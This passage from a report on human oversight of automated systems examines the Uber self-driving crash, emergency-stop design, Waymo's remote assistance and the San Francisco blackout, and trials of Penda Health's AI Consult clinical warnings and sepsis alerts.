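| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, Uber relied on the operator to see the danger. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing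 risks poorly, supervising operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the inattention that tends to develop when a system usually works.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. If she had needed three seconds again, an alert 1.2 seconds before the crash would have come too late. The system could not easily have alerted her much earlier, because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

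Automatic braking would probably have helped more than a better alert. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted it with a collision warning and emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes engaged at 1.4 seconds. Even if the operator did not react, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

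When no warning can come early enough for a person to act, the system has to protect people by itself, as Bainbridge argued for failures that unfold within seconds. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, calls it a mistake to assume that systems will hand over unusual cases, because a system can be very uncertain and still have no mechanism for passing the decision to anyone.

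The hotline screeners and the Uber operator both had a working control and evidence independent of the AI. The screeners used that evidence in every case because their job required it, while the operator could look away from hers for long periods without consequence.

### Why a stop button needs a safe state

The international standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets rules for emergency stops that suit someone with no time to think. A single action must trigger the stop, which must override all other functions in every operating mode. The machine must then stay stopped until someone resets it, and the reset must not restart it. The designer must also ensure that a person can decide to use the stop without having to consider its effects.

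That last rule gives the designer the hard task of finding a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system causes no further harm. Cutting the power immediately may not achieve this. ISO notes that equipment such as brakes and magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece in place, may need to keep running. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* summarises one type of stop in which the machine comes to a controlled halt with the power on and loses power only afterwards.

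The standard exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Switching off a ventilator, for example, can kill a patient who can't breathe unaided. If an AI system adjusts the ventilator's settings, a button that shut down both would force the nurse to think about the consequences before pressing it. The button should instead stop the adjustments, leave the ventilator running on the last settings a clinician approved, and call a clinician. It could be labelled "Stop AI adjustments (ventilator stays on)". The approved settings will become less suitable as the patient's condition changes, so this state is safe only for a limited time.

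Pausing has the same problem. If the plant technician pauses the AI's control of a valve, the flow stays where it was, which may be fine for an hour but wrong by evening. The office worker's agent should finish or reverse its current match before pausing, or it may leave a payment detached from one invoice and not yet attached to another.

Sometimes a system needs one safe state for the first few seconds and another for later. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a student in Santa Monica, California, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car stopped almost immediately, still in its traffic lane. A remote employee called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

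### Limits, undo and short lists of options

ISO does not allow an emergency stop to replace other safeguards. Limits set in advance require the least from an operator because they work whether or not she is paying attention. Operators could engage Uber's self-driving system only on roads the company had mapped. Uber also barred testing in heavy rain and snow, but it relied on operators to follow that rule.

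Limits can also block the action that would make people safe. Uber capped automatic braking at 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity), although police calculated that the car could average 0.92 g on that road. If braking within the cap could not prevent a collision, the system didn't brake hard even to reduce the impact. The NTSB found that this design increased the risk. A limit that lets the plant technician's system change the cooling flow by only 10% an hour should therefore not apply to emergency cooling.

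Reversible actions let an operator correct a mistake she notices late. An AI agent that processes invoices, for example, can restore a ledger entry but can't recall an email, so it could hold each email for ten minutes before sending it. Restoring the entry doesn't necessarily undo the consequences, since a supplier may already have acted on the wrong figure.

A designer can also restrict the operator to a few options. This speeds up answers and prevents some dangerous ones, but the right answer has to be on the list. "I can't tell" should nearly always be an option, and choosing it should leave the system in its safe state.

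### Answering a driverless taxi's questions

Waymo's remote staff routinely use controls of this kind. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how a car that meets an unusual arrangement of traffic cones may ask a remote agent which lane the cones are meant to close. The agent can watch live video, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The questions are often multiple choice, according to a Waymo statement quoted in The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*. In harder cases the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path, but the car may reject either.

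Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This ratio is possible because the agents only answer requests and don't watch the cars continuously. They need a driving licence and must pass tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. The work depends on understanding roads, so someone with no training in machine learning can do it.

The agents cannot drive the cars, so a wrong answer can't directly steer one into a wall. But the agents also can't do much in a situation the questions don't cover. When a Waymo was in the way during a shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer got in and drove it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

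An operator can answer even a short question wrongly. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB reports that another vehicle then passed the bus and the agent, in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, but nobody was hit. Waymo already knew about the underlying weakness and had issued a recall in December after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026).

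The question combined two facts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could refer to either. Asking "Is the stop arm out?", with the options "yes", "no" and "can't tell", would have been clearer. The wrong "no" sent the car past children, which was much worse than the delay a wrong "yes" would have caused. For a question like this, the car could wait for a second agent to agree before driving on.

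### What happened when hundreds of cars needed answers

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a human agent to confirm it is safe to go and wait for an answer. Waiting is a cautious default for one car, but many cars waiting at once can block the streets.

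Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator an account of that day. The cars coped for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Emergency workers moved two cars by hand.

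Those figures don't measure the backlog. Waymo points out that the stops include ordinary traffic delays. The regulator had asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo did not say how long cars waited for an answer. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings evidently went well.

Queues of this kind grow quickly. Suppose ten agents each need 30 seconds per question, and so answer 20 a minute together. They can keep up with 15 questions a minute, but at 30 a minute the queue grows by ten every minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another five minutes for an answer. As with alarm floods, a low average rate of questions can hide this problem, because a single event can trigger the same question from every car.

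Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an internal alert for surges in requests about dark signals. Staff can also now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their questions. That one decision can replace hundreds of identical answers, but a mistake would affect every car in the region. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

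### Controls that staff don't use

Some operators don't use the controls they have. EDPS points out that they may fear the consequences of rejecting advice that later proves right. A nurse who follows a wrong score can point to the score, but if she rejects a correct one, the mistake looks like hers alone. A hospital that reviews only overrides adds to this fear. Reviewing a sample of accepted outputs as well would show staff that they also need a reason to follow the AI.

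Some people who oversee a system lack the authority to change how it is used. EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of human control, because people are responsible for preventing harm that they have no power to prevent.

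Requiring a supervisor's approval may discourage overrides without preventing them. In Allegheny County, screeners needed this approval to close cases marked for mandatory investigation, and they still closed about a third of them. It isn't clear how many more they would have closed without the requirement. It would presumably be a much bigger obstacle if the supervisor were hard to reach, so the interface should name a deputy who can decide if the supervisor doesn't answer within a few minutes.

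Lack of time often keeps operators from using a stop control. If pausing an invoice agent means three hours of manual matching before the end of the day, an office worker has a strong reason to let it run. The law may require a stop function, but somebody still has to do the work after the system stops. A manager can decide in advance which tasks can wait and who will help with the rest.

Managers also leave their own controls unused. Uber filmed its operators, but the NTSB found that it rarely reviewed the recordings. The company had also removed the second operator from each car, which left the remaining operator with more to monitor and nobody beside her to notice the phone. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

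## Did a red, yellow and green warning system reduce errors in Kenyan clinics?

Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested its warning system with working clinicians and real patients. Few of the designs described so far have been tested this way. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years and then work under supervision for one. These officers diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no specialist to ask. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour.

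Penda's system, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which looks for mistakes and gaps while the patient is still in the room. The reply has one of three colours:

| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the officer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Open it or ignore it |
| Red | Safety-critical concern | A pop-up | Acknowledge it before continuing |

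The officer can acknowledge a red pop-up and close it without changing anything. Yellow warnings can matter too. Njeri describes a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. She saw a yellow warning about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

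### From a button to a background check

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. Officers had to click a button and choose what they wanted feedback on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's own audit of 100 cases found no harmful advice. But officers used the button in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice. A button also works best for an officer who already suspects a problem, and Njeri had no reason to ask about the baby's heart.

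Since January 2025, AI Consult has checked every visit automatically. Penda first tried running the check as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and was uncomfortable taking it back. The check now runs whenever an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to another. In testing, closing a red pop-up also counted as leaving a field, so it set off another check of the unfinished notes, which could produce another red pop-up.

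The early design showed only red pop-ups. When nothing appeared, officers waited because they couldn't tell whether the notes were fine or the check was still running. The green tick ended this wait, and the yellow bell let Penda raise moderate problems without interrupting anyone.

Penda sets the alert thresholds in the prompt, the written instructions that go to the model with each set of notes. The prompt includes examples of red, yellow and green cases. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because the officer needs them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. At first, gaps in the medical history triggered too many red alerts. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on them all would have required officers to drastically change how they record a history, so Penda loosened the threshold. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025)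 reports that early alerts also flagged missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

After the launch, replies slowed down as more officers used the system at once, and they arrived too late to be useful. Penda's staff discovered this by watching officers at work in every clinic, and engineers then cut the average reply time to under three seconds. Penda had already chosen GPT-4o for its speed. Slower "reasoning" models might have handled hard cases better, but their advice would have arrived after officers had made their decisions.

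### Fewer errors in the written record

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The study covers 57 officers who had the tool and 49 for whom it ran in shadow mode, without showing them its output. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, then rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table covers the main period, from 1 March.

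| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22 to 41% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1 to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7 to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7 to 18% | 14 |

Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579. Swapped digits probably explain the gap, since OpenAI gives 20,859 visits for the group with the tool and the paper gives 20,589. The discrepancy doesn't affect the error rates.

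The reductions are relative, and errors remained common. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 50%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. The physicians rating the visits applied a strict standard, but not very consistently. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance (kappa 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement of this kind tends to make a difference between groups look smaller, not to create one.

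A bias that is harder to dismiss is that the raters judged only the written record of each visit. If an officer listened to a child's chest but didn't write it down, a rater could count an error. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the rollout the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. Better note-taking may therefore explain some of the reduction in errors, especially in history-taking, where the reduction was largest. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the same kind of records, its ratings showed a larger reduction in treatment errors, 21.5%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because officers had learned to write notes that satisfy a language model.

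OpenAI funded the study, and its employees co-wrote the paper, helped with the analysis and selected the physicians. It also advised Penda on the tool. The physicians did not know who had AI Consult, which protects against one kind of favouritism, but OpenAI still had an interest in the result.

All 36 officers who answered a survey said AI Consult improved their care, and three-quarters called the improvement substantial, but 21 of the 57 officers did not reply. The extra care made visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without, which would add more than an hour to a day of 20 patients. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

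### A green tick on a wrong treatment

Korom and colleagues also compared the physicians' ratings with the colour of the last check in each visit, including checks in shadow mode. The table gives the share of visits with an error of each type:

| Last colour | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 23% | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 15% | 31% | 21% | 34% |

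The colours sort visits by risk for history, diagnosis and treatment, but carry almost no information for tests. An officer can't know this, because the same three colours appear in every category.

Physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the treatment check ended green (bottom row), the result that matters most for someone who trusts the system. Even allowing for strict raters, a tick suggests more than the check can support, as an "AI working correctly" message would on a plant dashboard. Officers needed to know that the check had finished, and the word "Checked" would show this without appearing to approve the prescription. Penda didn't test this wording, and Njeri's comment that the tool tells her when she is "on the right track" suggests that some officers value the approval.

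### Red warnings that nobody resolved

Penda's managers mainly tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category is still red. If an officer changes a prescription after a red warning, the system checks the new one and will probably return yellow or green, but the visit stays red if she closes the pop-up and changes nothing. Shadow mode gives the rate for officers who see no warnings, for comparison.

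| | Start of the rollout | End of the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, officers with alerts | 35 to 40% | 20% |
| Left in red, shadow mode | 35 to 40% | 40% |
| First check red, officers with alerts | 45% | 35% |
| First check red, shadow mode | 45 to 50% | 45 to 50% |

For the first few weeks, showing officers the warnings changed very little. Penda reviewed the red alerts and judged most of them good, so bad advice was not the main reason. Replies were slow, and some pop-ups didn't appear reliably. Some officers hadn't realised that red alerts were important. Others wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, when it was too late for the advice to help.

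An infant who died during this period had arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but Penda could not establish whether the officer saw them. Penda's reviewers thought that following the alerts might have prevented the harm. They reached the same conclusion about a young adult with chest pain who died after seeing an officer in the shadow-mode group, where the system had logged red alerts without displaying them.

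Besides making the system faster, Penda began coaching officers in March. A respected colleague in each clinic explained how to use the warnings and gave weekly feedback. In training sessions, managers used real cases to show how red alerts had improved patients' care. Coaches also asked officers to write their notes during the visit. Each officer with the tool received her left-in-red rate and her rank among colleagues, and many were surprised.

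The fall in first checks that came back red suggests that officers were learning to avoid mistakes before a warning appeared, but they may also have learned which words prevent a warning. The left-in-red rate has the same weakness as a target, because an officer can clear a red warning by changing the treatment or by adding a sentence to the notes. One officer complained that he got red warnings for giving injections even after he had documented that the patient was vomiting everything. If he is right, a manager should want him to leave that visit in red.

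At the tenth percentile, the left-in-red rate fell from 20% to zero. An officer with a rate of zero may be excellent, or may be giving in to every red warning, including the wrong ones. Among the officers who left the most visits in red, the rate rose again towards the end of the coaching period. Korom and colleagues suspect that these officers had stopped engaging with the system. As with override rates, only a review of the cases could show whether some of them had good reasons for leaving visits in red.

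### A trial that counted treatment failures

A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

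The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which officers had used the tool.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
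|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 | 17 |

After adjustment for clinic and officer, the estimated odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher odds, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely and that a modest one remains possible.

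The trial was much too small to detect a modest reduction in treatment failures. The researchers designed it to detect a halving, from 20 per 1,000 patients to 10. If the 13% fall in treatment errors from the earlier rollout were real and failures fell by the same proportion, the rate would drop only to about 17 per 1,000. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Physicians found treatment errors in about half the visits in the rollout, but only one in 50 patients in the trial had a treatment failure, so most of those errors evidently did no harm that a follow-up call two weeks later would reveal.

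### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

More patients had a treatment failure with AI Consult than without it, and yet the adjusted figure favours AI Consult. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of other patients, so the raw odds ratio is

(102 / 4,591) ÷ (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain why adjustment moves this to 0.77. The likeliest reason is that the two groups of patients came from different clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

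| | With the tool | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (sicker patients) | 96 of 4,000 failed (2.4%) | 60 of 2,000 failed (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 failed (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 failed (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 104 of 5,000 failed (2.1%) | 90 of 5,000 failed (1.8%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic. It looks harmful in the bottom row only because most of the patients treated with it attended clinic A, where failures are more common anyway. An adjusted analysis accounts for each clinic's underlying failure rate, so it comes closer to comparing patients within the same clinic.

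In the trial, patients from each clinic were split between the two groups about as unevenly as in the example. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group but only 9% of those in the other group. The Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI Consult group and 13% of the other. The earlier rollout had avoided much of this imbalance by splitting the officers within each clinic between groups.

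Individual officers could also have contributed. Each saw about 90 patients and would typically have about two failures. If one officer in the AI Consult group had ten, all ten would count in the raw total, but the adjusted analysis would attribute part of the excess to that officer.

The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model, and the result deserves some caution because adjustment changes its direction. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. NPR describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. A reader could easily take this to mean that fewer patients had failures with AI Consult, but the unadjusted count was slightly higher.

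### Had the trial's officers already used AI Consult?

The trial began enrolling patients in the same network four days after the rollout ended. The rollout study included 106 clinicians and the trial 103 officers, from a workforce that Korom and colleagues put at more than 100. Most of the trial's officers must therefore have worked at Penda during the rollout, and many had probably used the automatic warnings for up to 11 weeks. Even more staff had access to the earlier button, which *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o and colleagues, 2026) describes as part of the record system that every member of staff could use.

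In their article, Agweyu and colleagues don't discuss earlier use of AI Consult or describe a break to let its effects wear off. If the new random draw didn't account for officers' earlier groups, roughly half of those working without AI Consult in the trial would have used it that spring. PATH (2025), the non-profit that sponsored the trial, announced the trial on 11 March, while the rollout was still running.

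Earlier use could bias the result in either direction. Officers who had learned to avoid red warnings would keep some of that skill after losing the tool, which would shrink the difference between the groups and hide part of the benefit. But officers who had come to rely on the warnings might do worse without them, which would make AI Consult look better than it is. Comparing officers who had previously used the tool with those who hadn't might show which effect was larger, but the result would be imprecise because there were fewer than 200 treatment failures in total.

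Officers in the two groups also worked in the same clinics and could pass on what they had learned. A configuration mistake temporarily gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult, with 45 recorded violations. Both problems would tend to narrow the difference between the groups.

### Good advice that officers didn't follow

The trial provides unusually detailed evidence on what officers did with red alerts. The panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of them:

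| Panel's view of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

About 92% of the alerts were appropriate and 4% were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' decision about whether to follow it justified in only 28.4% of cases.

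Officers here neglected good advice more often than they followed wrong advice, the problem that much of this report has dealt with. The panel disapproved of 716 decisions, and at most 82 of those could have involved advice it had not rated appropriate. In at least 634 cases, then, the officer mishandled advice that the panel considered sound.

The 92% measures how often the panel judged the advice appropriate, not how often the problem deserved a pop-up, so it is not a positive predictive value. A request for a fuller history may be appropriate and still not worth interrupting an officer who has five more patients to see that hour. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. Her experience fits the panel's ratings and might explain some of the partial compliance. The ratings of red alerts also don't measure what the system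 missed.

Full compliance would also be a bad goal. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If a third of those visits each produced one red alert, and 1.1% of the alerts were unsafe and inappropriate, as in the sample, officers would receive nearly 1,500 pieces of unsafe advice a year through the system's most prominent warning. They need to be able to reject that advice without worrying about their rank.

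The panel also rated the quality of the records from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. But the researchers found little improvement in the particular decisions they examined. Among patients with a fever, antibiotic use was correct for 42% with the tool and 46% without. New diagnoses of high blood pressure and of malnutrition in young children did not differ significantly either. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed a real effect. Still, the contrast adds to the suspicion that the tool improves records more than care.

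### How much was the interface?

Both studies compare officers who had AI Consult with officers who did not, so they measure the combined effect of the model, the display and, in the rollout, coaching. Nobody has compared the three colours with a single kind of alert, or compared errors between the automatic version and the one with a button. Officers stopped waiting once they had the green tick, which is a good reason to add one but doesn't show whether it reduced errors.

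The parts of the intervention were not tested separately, but the change in results during the rollout gives some evidence about them. In February, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by an estimated 4%, though the data were also consistent with no effect. From March, after Penda had improved the system and begun the coaching, the estimated reduction was 13%. Korom and colleagues describe the later effect as significantly greater. A rough calculation from their published intervals is less conclusive, because a difference that large would appear by chance about 7 times in 100 if the true effect had stayed the same. For errors in the choice of tests, the reduction was slightly larger in February (14%) than afterwards (10%).

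The left-in-red rate changed far more clearly, but Penda made the replies faster and the pop-ups more reliable shortly before or while it coached the officers. Officers didn't yet have a well-built display in February, so that month's figures don't prove that such a display fails without coaching. Coaching that tells clinicians how they rank and goes through real cases with them could also improve care without any AI, and the officers in the shadow-mode group received no such rankings. It's similarly unclear how much Penda's older, rule-based reminders helped. Compliance with guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year of the reminders' introduction in 2019, but Penda was running other quality programmes at the time.

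In the trial, the researchers added no incentives or enforcement to make officers use the system, though some officers probably kept habits from the spring. Visits lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra three minutes from the rollout had disappeared. Officers may have become quicker with practice, or they may have spent less time on the warnings without the weekly feedback. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but that alone would not make officers act on it.

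## Who should receive an alert, and does a first reviewer help?

Penda's clinical officers got AI Consult's warnings directly, because each diagnosed and treated patients alone. A hospital or school district can instead send an alert first to a trained colleague, who checks it and passes it on only if it matters. This spares everyone else most of the false alerts, but checking takes time, the reviewer may dismiss a true alert, and the handover can fail.

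### What a screener adds to a threshold

On the invented ward of 1,000 patients, 20 will deteriorate, and the looser setting produces 16 true alerts and 98 false ones. Suppose a nurse screens all 114 and passes on 90% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones. Sensitivity after screening is then 80% × 90% = 72%.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting | Looser setting with a screener |
|---|---|---|---|
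| Alerts that reach the ward | 114 | about 42 | about 34 |
| True alerts among them | 16 | 13 | about 14 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 31% | 42% |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 4 | 7 | about 6 |

Here the screener does better than the stricter setting, with fewer interruptions and fewer missed patients. She can do this only if she has information the model doesn't, for example from the notes or from looking at the patient. If she saw only the score, she would be applying a higher threshold by hand. She also has to recognize true alerts reliably. If she passed on only 70% of them, the ward would learn of 11 deteriorating patients, fewer than under the stricter setting.

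The screener still has to check all 114 alerts, but she expects the interruptions. Because she sees every alert, she also gets more practice than ward nurses would if they shared them, and can learn, for example, that a slipping cuff often causes a high score. She needs to find out what happened to the patients afterwards, including those whose alerts she didn't pass on, or she may become more confident in her mistakes.

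Screening saves the most interruptions when few alerts are true. But that is also when a screener is most likely to stop looking carefully, because people watching for signals report fewer of them as they learn how rare they are. A hospital could check for this by planting known cases among the alerts, as the Duolingo researchers did with their proctors.

Whether the delay from a first reviewer matters depends on how much warning the system gives. Ten minutes of checking is a small part of a four-hour warning about sepsis, but would be far too long for a possible gun in a school.

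### Nurses first: the COMPOSER sepsis alert

A hospital system in San Diego sends alerts from COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that predicts sepsis, to emergency-department nurses, who decide whether to tell a physician. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina et al., 2024) explains that an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and would not see a pop-up until she opened the right patient's chart, while nurses open charts more often. This explanation comes from the researchers' experience, not from a measurement. Still, it shows that a first reviewer need not slow an alert down, because an alert sent directly to a busy doctor may wait longer than one that a nurse reads and passes on.

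The nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts. Patients whose alerts reached a physician were more likely to get antibiotics on time, and Boussina and colleagues suggest this is one way the system might have reduced deaths. But the nurses presumably passed on the alerts about patients who looked ill, and physicians would probably have treated those patients faster anyway. Judging how well the nurses screened also requires knowing how many patients behind the other 45% of alerts turned out to have sepsis.

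The study compared 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments before and after the alert was introduced. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025), which uses the same model, reports an associated 17% relative fall in mortality, which would be a drop from 12% to about 10%, for example. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in the hospital over the same period. Boussina and colleagues speculate that the alert made staff more aware of sepsis in general, which could have helped patients who never triggered one. Since no group of physicians received the alerts directly, the study can't show whether the nurses' screening contributed to the improvement.

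Even so, *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* (2024), a commentary on the study, notes that few medical AI models progress beyond tests on old records and even fewer have shown clinically meaningful benefits in randomised trials.

### Nurses at a dashboard: Sepsis Watch

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses did the screening using a dashboard. The hospital's system, Sepsis Watch, estimates every hour how likely each patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed the workflow while others were still developing the model. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital put the system into use.

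*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) reports that on an average day of the six-month pilot, 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and about 7 more were at high risk. If the two groups don't overlap, that is about one patient every 70 minutes, which gives the nurses regular practice and leaves them time to look at each case properly. The emergency department has about 80,000 visits a year, or roughly 220 a day, so the dashboard directs the nurses to about a tenth of the patients.

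More than 20% of adults admitted through the department develop sepsis by the hospital's definition. At a base rate of 20%, two-thirds of the alerts from the invented ward's looser setting would be correct. A screener at Duke therefore has fewer false alerts to remove than one on an ordinary ward, and the case for having her depends more on whether she makes sure that treatment starts.

The system ran 99.34% of the time during the pilot. It was down for about 29 hours over six months, and staff needed another way to spot sepsis during those hours. They also need one when the nurse at the dashboard is ill or busy with an emergency, so a service that relies on one screener needs a named substitute.

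There is little evidence that Sepsis Watch benefited patients. The 2025 review claims that it improved care, citing that 62.16% of patients received antibiotics within three hours and 89.83% had blood cultures taken as required. But according to the review's own wording, both figures date from before the hospital introduced the system, so they are a baseline and can't show improvement. The review also describes a later test of the model on 205,005 patient encounters in four emergency departments at Summa Health, another hospital group. That test can show whether the model still detects sepsis elsewhere, but not whether Duke's nurse-run routine would work there.

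In the Advance Alert Monitor programme at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, nurses who work remotely screen alerts about deteriorating patients. They can cover many wards and specialise in the task. But they can't see problems at the bedside, such as a slipped blood pressure cuff, so they depend on the patient's record and on talking to someone who can.

### Kidney alerts sent straight to clinicians

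Most of the randomised evidence is about alerts that go directly to the treating clinician. One such alert is for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that affects up to 18% of general inpatients. It fires when a blood test shows a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The alert uses a fixed rule, not a trained model, but clinicians still have to notice it, judge it and act, so the results are relevant to AI alerts too.

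In 2021, Wilson and colleagues published a randomised trial of this alert in six US hospitals. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports that the results varied substantially between hospitals. In the non-teaching hospitals, more patients died with the alerts than with usual care, according to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024). A difference in one group of hospitals may be due to chance, but it is still a serious warning because people tend to assume that an extra alert is at worst annoying.

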